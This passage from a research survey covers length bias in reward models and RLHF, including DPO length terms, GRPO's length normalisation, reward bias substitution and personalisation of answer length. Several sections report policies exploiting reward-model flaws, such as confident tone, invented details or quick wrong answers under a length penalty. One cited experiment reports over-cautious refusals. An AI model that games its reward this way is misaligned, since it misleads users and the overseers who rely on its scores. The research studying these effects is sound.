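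For answers shorter than about 100 tokens, the reward rose almost in a straight line with length. For longer answers it flattened, and in some cases it fell slightly for the longest ones. The turning point may not apply to current chatbots, since most answers in this test were under 300 tokens.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. For the last three rows, the reward models relabelled 8,000 pairs for DPO, and GPT-4 compared the answers after DPO with those of the starting model.

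| | Standard | Linear penalty | Separate length score | Learned curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with raters | 70.1% | 70.5% | 70.1% | 69.8% |
| Agreement where raters chose the longer answer | 80.7% | 79.8% | 78.6% | 73.6% |
| Agreement where raters chose the shorter answer | 56.9% | 59.0% | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Average tokens after DPO | 254 | 227 | 244 | 174 |
| Win rate after DPO | 61.7% | 62.9% | 63.2% | 67.3% |
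| Length-controlled win rate after DPO | 58.6% | 57.7% | 58.9% | 62.2% |

The learned curve produced the shortest answers and the highest win rates, so a judge's preference for longer answers can't explain its success. With Gemma 2 9B, the curve also shortened answers, from 267 tokens with the standard reward model to 189, but it raised the length-controlled win rate by only about two points.

The reward model's agreement with raters fell by seven points on pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer. Zhao and colleagues argue that this drop doesn't show a loss of ability, because a reward model that only counted words would get all of these pairs right. Their argument holds for pairs the standard reward model had judged correctly only because of length. In other pairs, the longer answer may have been better, and the reward model may have become worse at identifying it.

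### Changing neurons when the reward model scores an answer

A reward model can also be corrected after training by changing the activity of some of its neurons. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons whose activity rises or falls with the length of an answer. They did the same for four other features: the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and words repeated from the prompt. When the model scores an answer, their method sets the selected neurons to their median values from a sample of 500 test items.

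Suppose a neuron has a value of 0.2 for a short answer and 1.0 for a long one, and its median is 0.5. Setting it to 0.5 for both answers stops it from contributing to the difference in their scores. But if the neuron also responds to something useful in the long answer, that information is lost too. *One Bias After Another* instead removes a single direction that represents verbosity across many neurons.

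The researchers applied their correction to two reward models, changing 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX. They then used the corrected models' scores to choose DPO training pairs for Llama 3 8B, and compared the results with those from a linear penalty of 0.001 per character and from the curve by Huang and colleagues. Before DPO, Llama's answers averaged 1,968 characters and had a win rate of 32.1% on AlpacaEval.

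| Correction | Average characters, GRM | Win rate, GRM | Average characters, FsfairX | Win rate, FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,193 | 47.5% | 2,368 | 49.7% |
| Linear penalty | 1,571 | 40.2% | 1,881 | 46.9% |
| Curve subtraction | 2,119 | 47.6% | 1,929 | 47.1% |
| Selected neurons | 2,201 | 50.1% | 2,345 | 51.2% |

Changing the neurons hardly affected the length of the answers, so this method would do little for someone who wants shorter ones. The small gains in win rate may come from correcting other features of style, or partly from chance. Shinoda and colleagues present the modest changes as an advantage, since the penalty and the curve often lowered ordinary win rates.

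The table also shows the problem with using the same penalty for every reward model. With GRM, the linear penalty made answers 20% shorter than before DPO, while the curve left them slightly longer. With FsfairX, the two corrections had similar effects. The penalty still produced the highest length-controlled win rates, about 44% with both reward models, so which correction is best depends on whether win rates are controlled for length.

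### Including the requested length in the comparison

Each of these corrections tries to stop length from affecting the score. That makes little sense when a user asks for a particular length. If someone requests no more than 100 words, a 300-word answer doesn't meet the request, however good its content.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, train a reward model to distinguish the quality of an answer's content from its compliance with a length requirement. Their version of the Bradley-Terry model learns from an expanded dataset designed to teach both, and they apply it to reward models and to direct preference optimization (DPO). In preliminary tests, models with ordinary fine-tuning consistently struggled to follow explicit length instructions, even though length strongly affects how such models judge answers.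 The researchers report that the new training improves compliance with length instructions and reduces length bias across several models and datasets.

This approach treats length as part of the request. It can't determine what length suits a user who hasn't stated one.

### Length growth under DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so reducing its length bias needs a different method. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) studied DPO with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and two datasets in which the preferred answers were only slightly longer. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogues, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in summaries of Reddit posts. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of $\beta$ made them longer still, as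 the earlier formula for the shift in length predicts.

A developer who checked only the training data would have missed the length bias. The policy's probabilities imply a score for each answer, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This score had little or no correlation with length among the training answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation among new answers written by the policy.

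Park and colleagues derive their correction by subtracting $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the usual training objective. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \alpha|y| + \beta\big[\log\pi^*(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares them. With $y_w$ as the preferred answer and $y_l$ as the rejected one, the new loss is

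$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

The $\alpha$ term discourages longer answers, despite its plus sign. At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms are zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, the expression in brackets is 1, and the pair affects the policy with a strength of $1 - \sigma(1)$, or 0.27. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the strength is 0.73. Without the extra term, both strengths would be 0.5. The policy learns most from choices that length can't explain, as in the method by Shen and colleagues.

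Raising $\beta$ also shortens answers, but it limits everything else the policy can learn. Park and colleagues therefore compared policies whose answers had about the same average length. Win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries for policies with a low $\beta$ and the length term than for policies with only a high $\beta$. GPT-4 judged 256 answers for each policy.

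In one run on the dialogues, the length term also let the policy keep improving for longer. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. Further training made them longer but no better. With the length term, the policy kept improving over two full passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. The researchers suggest that length is an easy feature to learn first, and that removing its advantage lets the policy learn harder ones.

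Some developers repeat DPO over several rounds, using each new policy to write the answers for the next round, so any preference for length can build up. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes a policy that also labels its own training pairs. Without a correction, the winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. With a length penalty, they were on average 21 characters shorter.

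But balanced training pairs don't guarantee shorter answers. In another experiment with repeated rounds, *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports that a length penalty cut the average answer only from 1,709 characters to 1,689. The loss function from Park and colleagues cut it to 1,613, with almost no change in win rate.

### How GRPO can favour long wrong answers

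A training algorithm can add a length bias of its own, even when the reward is correct. GRPO grades each answer relative to its group, and this grade is called the advantage, $A$. In the original version, the algorithm averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group. Each token in answer $i$ therefore becomes more or less likely with a strength of

$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}$$

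The table applies this to two correct answers and two wrong ones.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Advantage | Strength per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 100 | +1 | +0.0100 |
| Correct and long | 400 | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong and short | 100 | −1 | −0.0100 |
| Wrong and long | 400 | −1 | −0.0025 |

Training encourages short correct answers more strongly than long correct ones, and discourages long wrong answers less than short wrong ones. A model that often fails can therefore drift towards long wrong answers, even though the reward does not depend on length.

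*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this problem and proposes a correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It removes the division by answer length, so every token in the table would have a strength of +1 or −1. It also removes the division by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives some questions more weight than others. The paper finds the same division by length in many public versions of PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that is common in RLHF.

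Other experiments support parts of this explanation. *R²PO* (2026) compares early and late stages of GRPO on 100 mathematics problems. Correct answers stayed at about 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. This is the expected direction, but both the change and the sample are small. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a related training method produced longer answers when it learned from both correct and wrong answers than from correct ones alone.

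*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) also reports that dividing by the standard deviation made answers to number puzzles lengthen faster early in training. Training only on negative advantages reproduced this growth, while training only on positive ones did not.

Removing the division by length may not be enough to stop answers growing. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes training a trillion-parameter reasoning model with a loss that counts every token. The model's output kept growing, and the researchers argue that such a loss gives long answers too much credit. When they raised the maximum length from 16,000 tokens to 32,000, the model wrote nearly twice as much for little extra reward. But this comparison changed only the limit, so it can't show that the loss was responsible.

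Most of these experiments reward correct answers to mathematics problems and puzzles, but the arithmetic is the same when a reward model supplies the scores. A long answer that scores below the group's average gets a weaker correction per token than a short answer with the same score. This could lengthen a chatbot's answers even if its reward model had no length bias.

### Penalising length only in good answers

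A length penalty can also give a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and each token subtracts 0.001 points. A correct answer of 1,200 tokens then scores −0.2, while a wrong answer of 100 tokens scores −0.1. The policy would get more reward by giving up quickly on hard problems.

Developers can avoid this by penalising length only in correct answers and limiting the penalty to, say, 0.5 points. Every correct answer then scores at least 0.5 and every wrong one scores zero, so brevity affects only how correct answers rank against each other. Weng and colleagues used a similar rule for general quality, giving a brevity bonus only to answers that scored above average.

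The rule depends on a reliable test of which answers are good. A program can check a calculation, but a reward model has to assess whether advice is complete. If the model can't detect that an answer leaves out a warning, the bonus will favour that answer.

### What the methods assume about length

The corrections make different assumptions about the role that length should have in a score.

| Method | Assumption about length |
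|---|---|
| Pairs edited to change only length or content | Length has no value when the content stays the same |
| Separate length score | Quality should have no correlation with length across the data |
| Linear penalty or length term in DPO | Every extra token has the same cost, whatever it contains |
| Curve subtraction | Longer answers are no better on average |
| Setting selected neurons to their medians | Signals that vary with length should not affect the score |
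| Length requirement in the comparison | The right length depends on the request |
| Dr. GRPO | The reward alone should decide whether length matters |

Editing the pairs comes closest to removing length bias in the strict sense, because an answer can still win by containing more. The method depends mostly on the quality of the editing, and the reward models from that experiment were barely better than chance on a general test. The penalty and the curve are easier to use, but they deduct as much from a thorough answer as from a padded one of the same length.

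None of these methods includes a variable for the user. Shen, Chen, Huang, Park, Kim, Zhao, Shinoda and their colleagues report the results of their main experiments by model, dataset, task or answer length, but not by user group. Chen and colleagues also discarded all prompts and answers that were not in English.

Correcting for the average length bias can leave differences between groups untouched. Suppose a reward model adds 0.001 points per token for one group's requests and 0.003 for another's, perhaps because the groups write in different languages. With the same starting lengths and $\beta$ as in the first worked example, training lengthens the first group's answers from 200 tokens to 250 and the second's to 350. If the groups are equally large, a correction based on all the data subtracts about 0.002 per token. Training then shortens the first group's answers to 150 tokens and lengthens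 the second's to 250. The average returns to 200 tokens and a pooled test would show no bias, but the gap between the groups is still 100 tokens.

A separate curve for each language could reduce this gap, and Huang and colleagues found that a few hundred scored answers were enough to fit one. But separate curves would also erase any real difference in how much detail speakers of those languages want, unless developers first asked them.

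## Do answers improve when length is penalised?

Developers usually test a length correction on a fixed set of answers, but the policy they then train with it writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a correction can pass this test and still make the policy worse. Training still pushes the policy towards higher scores after length stops earning points, so the policy may exploit something else the reward model overvalues, such as a confident tone. They call this shift reward bias substitution.

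### Why a correction can pass its test and still fail

The first worked example followed length alone. When a reward model responds to several features, the shift in each one also depends on how it varies with the others in the starting model's answers. If the features are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of them, the average of feature $j$ changes by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \mathrm{cov}(j,k)\,w_k$$

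where $w_k$ is the weight of feature $k$ in the reward. Removing the weight on length therefore changes average quality by $-\mathrm{cov}(\text{length},\text{quality})\,w_{\text{length}}/\beta$. Quality falls if the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, and rises if they tend to be worse. The same holds for confidence. If longer answers contain more hedging, rewarding length had been encouraging hedges, and removing that reward makes the policy more confident even though the weight on confidence is unchanged.

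The table applies this to four starting models, with $\beta$ and all the weights set to 1 and each feature measured in standard deviations. It adapts an example from a proof by Lamparth and colleagues.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
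| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

There are two further classes. In one, the correction changes neither quality nor any other unwanted feature. In the other, the outcome depends on which answers developers used to fit the correction. The classification ignores whether a side effect increases or decreases an unwanted feature, so a policy that became less overconfident without becoming more accurate would also count as substitution.

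All four starting models in the table can have the same reward model, correction and test answers. Any score calculated from those answers, such as accuracy or the correlation with length, is then identical in all four cases. The first theorem is therefore that developers cannot use such a score to distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if they know the true quality of every test answer.

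The theorem proves that this can happen, but not how often. It relies on test answers that differ from the starting model's own. Developers who know $\beta$ and test on the starting model's answers can reweight those answers to estimate the result of training. The estimate is unreliable if training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

According to the second theorem, developers can identify the outcome if they also compare answers from policies trained with and without the correction, and track true quality and every other unwanted feature. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because changes in quality and those features define the classes of outcome. In practice, developers rarely know an answer's true quality, and they can track only the features they think of. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy (a tendency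 to agree with the user), and testing each correction on at least two starting models.

### A training run with three penalties

To look for substitution in practice, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO and Skywork's Llama 8B reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and trained four copies at each penalty. They tested the trained models on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, which required free-form answers. Each trivia answer included the model's estimate of the probability that the answer was correct.

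| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance of being more confident in a right answer than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Without a length penalty, RLHF left accuracy and confidence where they had started, so the penalty caused the damage, not RLHF itself. On TriviaQA, the heavier penalty lowered accuracy by 15 points and raised confidence by four, widening the gap between them from 24 points to 43.

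Lamparth and colleagues explain the result by saying that hedges add words and that reward models tend to score them lower. *One Bias After Another* found a bias towards overconfidence in current reward models. This could explain the rise in confidence, but it explains the loss of accuracy less well, since stating a higher probability doesn't make an answer wrong. The researchers did not test whether confidence had begun to have a greater effect on the policy's reward, or count how often the policies refused to answer.

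The loss may have more to do with how heavy the penalty was. At 8 points per 100 tokens, cutting 50 tokens is worth four points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer with a four-point lead has a 98% chance of being preferred, so a policy could increase its total score by replacing a good answer with a shorter one that the reward model scored clearly lower. At half that strength, the changes in accuracy and confidence were small enough to be due to chance. The results also varied widely between copies. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the heavier penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

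The experiment used only one small policy, one reward model and one form of penalty, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. Other research suggests that the side effects vary. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with different models in which a policy trained with a length penalty made over-cautious refusals, almost the opposite of overconfidence. They also cite an audit which found that the reward model in their own experiment gave higher scores to answers with invented supporting details or a made-up quotation from a named official, and a policy could learn to exploit these preferences too.

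Models can also become overconfident without a length penalty. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows the Tülu 3 models through training, with answers held to about three tokens at every stage. By one of the paper's measures, the share of confidently wrong answers rose from 0.28% in the base model to 1.16% after instruction tuning, 2.79% after DPO and 3.83% after the final stage.

### Retesting curve subtraction

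Lamparth and colleagues also retested the curve correction by Huang and colleagues. They used five reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt, before and after the correction. The correction almost removed the pooled correlation between length and score on AlpacaEval, but best-of-N depends on the correlations within each prompt. The table shows these first, then the effect on the chosen answers.

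| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before and after | School mathematics, before and after | AlpacaEval win rate against uncorrected picks | Mathematics accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 / 0.048 | 0.297 / 0.015 | 50.4% | 32.8% / 32.3% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | −0.061 / −0.099 | 0.030 / 0.146 | 48.7% | 71.5% / 67.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 / −0.065 | 0.022 / 0.112 | 50.1% | 68.3% / 68.3% |
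| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 / −0.138 | −0.005 / 0.134 | 48.2% | 71.9% / 71.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 / −0.228 | −0.024 / 0.074 | 51.2% | 65.8% / 66.2% |

The correction worked on the old DeBERTa model, but it made the four newer models favour shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer answers in mathematics. The new bias was usually stronger than the original.

A likely reason is that the curve mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers. On AlpacaEval, prompts that need long answers may get higher scores, which would make the curve too steep for any single prompt. In mathematics, hard problems may have long solutions with low scores. The curve would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would reward length.

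The effect on the chosen answers was small, with win rates all within two points of 50%. The exception was the Ai2 model's mathematics accuracy, which fell by 3.6 points. The researchers used a single untuned setting, though, and Huang and colleagues reported clear gains when they trained policies on corrected scores. The rival method in this test, which removes a verbosity direction from inside the reward model, did better overall, but it too made the Ai2 model's picks on AlpacaEval worse. Two of the researchers, Lamparth and Fein, helped develop that method.

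### Shorter answers and agreement with the user

Length could also be linked to sycophancy, since an assistant may need more words to tell people they are wrong than to agree with them. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the writer of every post in the study to be at fault.

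After adjusting for the model and the post, responses that an LLM judge marked as endorsing the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters (roughly 20 words) shorter than the rest. When the models gave a separate one-word verdict on who was at fault, that verdict was not reliably linked to the length of the full response.

A length penalty might therefore favour responses that side with the user, but the evidence is only a correlation, and the training run did not confirm it. When a user challenged their correct answers, policies trained without a penalty abandoned 58% of them, compared with 65% under the lighter penalty and 60% under the heavier one, so there was no clear trend.

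### What published methods have measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing reward model biases and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five made answers worse in at least one setting, though for two of them this appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. Another twelve improved answers by some measure, but their developers did not track enough other features. The developers of the remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

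The twelve include the methods by Shen, Chen, Kim, Zhao, Cai and their colleagues. They may all have worked as intended. The survey shows that nobody has looked thoroughly for side effects, not that these methods have them.

One of the five is the length term that Park and colleagues added to DPO. With $\beta$ at 0.05, it lowered the win rate for summaries of Reddit posts from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues called the drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. With 256 answers per policy, the difference has a standard error of about four points, which supports their estimate.

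Narrow testing can also miss the harm from brevity in a commercial product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction added to the coding assistant's prompt in April 2026. It limited text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had found no loss of quality. After users complained about the assistant, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the instruction four days after its release. Although this change did not involve training, the problem was similar because the initial tests did not cover what the change damaged.

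### When shorter outputs stay accurate

Other researchers have shortened models' outputs with little loss of accuracy. Most of these experiments involve reasoning models and questions whose answers a program can check. In *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), the reward for brevity applies only to correct solutions to problems that the model usually solves. Outputs became much shorter while performance stayed close to its original level. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* reports that combining a length penalty with detailed scoring of the reasoning kept response length stable while accuracy improved.

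Penalising length has limits. *DLER* (2025) finds that cutting off outputs at a maximum length works about as well as more complicated penalties, and that penalties mostly differ in how they balance accuracy against length. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), accuracy holds fairly steady as outputs shrink, then collapses once they are shorter than the model needs.

In these experiments, a program checks the result, so a policy gains little from a short wrong answer, especially if only correct answers can earn the bonus for brevity. In the 3B training run, by contrast, the penalty applied to every answer, and only the reward model's estimate of what people would prefer protected accuracy. Much of the text that reasoning models cut is intermediate reasoning that users may never read, so these results don't show whether final answers keep their caveats.

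The effect of a length penalty also depends on the starting model. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) applies the same penalty to a model at two stages of its earlier training, on a task of multiplying a list of numbers. Training failed from the earlier stage but produced accurate, brief answers from the later one. By then, the model had learned to write correct answers of medium length, which the penalty could favour. This fits the first theorem, in which the same correction succeeds with one starting model and fails with another.

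Shortening ordinary factual answers can improve their accuracy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and checked each statement against Wikipedia and Google. About 94.5% of statements were correct when they asked for 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. To test whether early mistakes cause later ones, they planted an error in the first sentence, but the rest of the biography was about 91% accurate with or without it. They conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and has to use less reliable ones as it continues.

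If the number of statements grows in proportion to length, the 500-word biography contains nearly five times as many true statements as the 100-word one, but almost nine times as many false ones. A reader who wants a few reliable facts is better off with the short version. However, GPT-4o was prompted to write at each length, not trained to be brief. It could have shortened the biography by leaving out the facts it was least certain of, whereas a policy trained with a length penalty learns to make the cuts that reduce its reward least.

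A length penalty can make text harder to read even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Many of the sentences allowed an optional word such as "that", which people tend to include when the words that follow are hard to predict.

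Without a KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model drop "that" more than 98% of the time, regardless of context. The model also began to drop the word in phrases not covered by this training, such as "sure that", although the change rarely spread to unrelated constructions. It still did its task correctly, so an accuracy test would have missed the change. Clark and colleagues chose features that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty, but they did not ask people to read the sentences.

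### What users lose when caveats go first

Readers use hedges to judge how sure to be and caveats to judge when advice doesn't apply. Both are easy to cut because the answer still looks complete without them. In "Ibuprofen is fine for a headache, unless you have a stomach ulcer or take blood thinners," the warning is about 11 tokens long, so the heavier penalty in the 3B run would deduct nearly 0.9 points for it. The warning would survive only if it raised the reward model's score by more than that, and reward models sometimes give careful wording lower scores.

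A length penalty can make answers less accurate while saving readers little time. The heavier penalty shortened the average answer by 34 tokens, or about 25 words, which most people read in a few seconds. On TriviaQA, the policies trained with it gave 59 wrong answers in every 100 instead of 44, and their stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers to trust.

The length penalty probably does the most harm to people least able to check an answer, but this is an inference, because none of these experiments compared groups of users. Suppose an expert notices 80% of wrong answers and a beginner notices 20%. If both rely on a policy with the error rates from the TriviaQA test, the expert accepts about 9 wrong answers in 100 without the penalty and 12 with it. The beginner's number rises from 35 to 47. If an answer leaves out a caveat, the expert can also supply it from memory, while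 the beginner may not know it is missing.

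## Can users set the length themselves?

A length penalty shortens everyone's answers, even for users who want detail. Developers could instead fit the length to each user by asking how much detail they want or inferring it from their past choices. The benefit depends on how much people's tastes differ. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated this from 128,317 comparisons of English answers on Arena.

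### How much tastes differ on Arena

Visitors cast these votes between June and August 2024 and between April and July 2025. For every answer, the researchers recorded 13 features of style, including length, tables, emoji and links. They also had a language model score its factual accuracy from 0 to 10. They then fitted a formula for how much a user values an answer. Leaving out terms for a few attributes of the models and for the answer's position on the screen, it is

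$$V = \sum_k (b_k + \nu_k)\,x_k + \delta - a\,L(s)$$

Here $x_k$ is the amount of style feature $k$ in the answer, $b_k$ is the average user's taste for it, which varies with the prompt, and $\nu_k$ is how much this user's taste differs from the average. The term $\delta$ is the extra appeal of the model that wrote the answer. $L(s)$ is the value lost when the accuracy score is $s$ instead of 10, and $a$ is how much this user cares about accuracy. The Bradley-Terry curve converts the difference in $V$ between two answers into the probability of choosing one of them, and users can also reject both. The researchers assumed that each $\nu_k$ follows a bell curve across users and estimated its width.

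The average taste for length is 0.39, and the standard deviation of $\nu$ is 0.30. One unit of $x$ is a standard deviation in the logarithm of length. About a tenth of the answers had fewer than 81 tokens and a tenth had more than 1,700, so one unit makes an answer roughly three times as long. The average user would prefer the longer answer 60% of the time if nothing else differed, but would prefer an answer with a perfect accuracy score to one that scores 7 only 57% of the time. On these figures, an answer that scores 7 for accuracy would narrowly beat one with a perfect score that is a third as long.

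The researchers estimate that 9% of users prefer shorter answers, meaning their $\nu$ for length is below −0.39. The PRISM reanalysis gave the same share, although its typical answer had 57 words and Arena's answers averaged 800 tokens. Most people therefore still seem to prefer longer answers even when answers are already much longer, at least among people who vote on Arena.

The 9% is estimated from the tail of an assumed bell curve, not counted from actual users, and it applies to an average prompt. One of the paper's three scores for prompts is closely related to how much users want length. The average taste for length falls to 0.13 on prompts one standard deviation below average on this score, and about a third of users would prefer the shorter answer. About two-thirds would prefer it on prompts two standard deviations below average.

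The votes are also not enough to tell whether the same people consistently prefer short answers. Arena links only some votes to the same visitor, and the researchers treated every vote separately, so someone who wants detail one day and brevity the next looks the same as two people with opposite tastes. If half the variance in taste came from people changing their preferences in this way, only about 3% of users would consistently prefer shorter answers.

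Other features of the study could make the share too low. The formula has no ideal length, so it can't describe a reader who wants 300 words rather than 100 or 900. The accuracy judge checked whether statements were correct and ignored helpfulness, so the preference for length probably includes a preference for thoroughness. Arena's visitors also chose whether to vote, and someone who gave up halfway through a long answer may not have voted.

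### What fitting answers to users could achieve

Fradkin and colleagues used the formula to predict how users would respond to several kinds of personalisation. They collected answers from ten models to 4,916 prompts and simulated 1,000 users, drawing their tastes from the estimated distributions. The baseline was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user.

| What the service does | What it knows about the user | Predicted win rate against the baseline |
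|---|---|---|
| Picks the best of ten models' answers | Nothing beyond the prompt | 54% |
| Gives each user one model for every prompt | Exact tastes | 55% |
| Picks the best of ten models' answers | Exact tastes | 65% |
| Picks the best of ten models' answers | 40 past choices | 60% |
| Picks a model before it has answered | 40 past choices | 54% |
| Tells Gemini 2.5 Pro what the user likes | Exact tastes | 68% |
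| Picks from six models' answers, written with and without such instructions | Exact tastes | 77% |

Knowing the user's tastes as well as the prompt raises the win rate from 54% to 65%. Some of this gain comes from having several answers to choose from, because picking the best of ten answers from Gemini alone would win 61% of the time. Choosing a model in advance works much less well, because the same model's answers to one prompt vary a lot.

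Instructions take less computation, because one model writes one answer. For each of 100 simulated users, the researchers turned the user's strongest preferences into up to four instructions, such as keeping the answer short or leaving out links. Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered 100 prompts for each user. Its answers suited the intended user, but under the average user's preferences they won only 49% of comparisons with new answers written without instructions.

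Much of the 68% has little to do with length. A user's taste became an instruction only if it was more than 0.35 from the average, and by the paper's estimates only about a quarter of users have a taste for length that unusual. Links account for 42% of the gain over a fresh answer, partly because users differ widely in how much they like them. The formula credits a link even if it doesn't work. If users didn't care about links, instructions would win 61% of the time and picking among ten models' answers would win 64%.

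Changing only the length of an answer brings a modest gain, even for a user with unusual tastes. A user whose taste for length is two standard deviations below average (−0.21) would prefer an answer a third as long, but otherwise identical, 55% of the time.

No real person compared the personalised answers with the baseline. The test used the same estimated tastes to produce the instructions and to grade the results, so it measures how well the answers fit the formula's estimate of what users like, without checking whether the formula is right.

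### Why real people gained less

The PRISM-X experiment by Kirk and colleagues tested personalisation on the people it was meant for, but training on each person's own ratings was only marginally better than training on everyone's ratings pooled. The difference in odds implies that people choosing between the two models' opening answers would pick the personalised one about 53% of the time. The closest comparison in the Arena simulation is between picking answers for a particular user and picking them for the average user, and there the answer picked for the particular user wins 62% of the time.

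Participants were less likely to choose an opening answer when the prompt included information about them. Some prompts described the participant's age, gender, employment and other demographic details. Others also included a profile that GPT-4o had written from the participant's stated preferences and earlier conversations. Participants chose the resulting answers 17.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for a generic model given no information about them.

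Length explains most of that gap. The answers written with personal information averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57, so being 44 characters shorter should multiply them by

$$1.57^{-0.44} \approx 0.82$$

The measured figure was 0.80. Personal information had apparently shortened the answers for people who mostly liked longer ones.

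The two projects also gave the models different information. Fradkin and colleagues supplied specific instructions about tables, links or length, derived from tastes they knew exactly. Kirk and colleagues supplied descriptions of a person, from which the model had to infer what that person wanted from an answer. Scores within PRISM-X also varied with the information supplied. Participants gave conversations an average of 59 points out of 100 when the prompt contained the fuller profile and 52 when it contained only demographic details. The individually trained model, which learned from ratings instead of a description, scored 65.

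The answers in PRISM-X were also too short to differ much. At about 60 words, they had little room for the tables and lists of links that produced much of the predicted gain on Arena. Kirk and colleagues personalised Llama models, which may be worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at using information about a user. PRISM-X may therefore understate how much personalisation could improve longer answers from stronger models.

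The simulation probably overstates this, because it assumes that tastes stay fixed from one prompt to the next. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that the weight people gave to length varied about as much between one person's conversations as between people. General preferences may be steadier. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how they wanted AI to behave, 92% agreed that it still applied. But it is hard to tell from a stable wish for "clear and helpful" answers whether someone wants 100 words or 500 today.

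Longer answers explained only part of the individually trained model's advantage over the generic one. After a correction for length, people still chose it significantly more often and ranked and rated it significantly higher. The advantage of the model trained on pooled ratings shrank more after the correction.

### Whether reward models follow a wish for brevity

A reward model can favour brevity for one user and detail for another only if developers add the user's wishes to its input. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models use this information well. They created 288 user profiles by combining 18 sets of values, taken from people's answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 combinations of style preferences covering verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth.

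GPT-4o wrote answers to 24 prompts from PRISM and rewrote them in each style. Verbose versions averaged 218 words and concise ones 49. Four LLM judges and two reward models that Skywork had trained on preference data then had to choose the answer that suited a profile.

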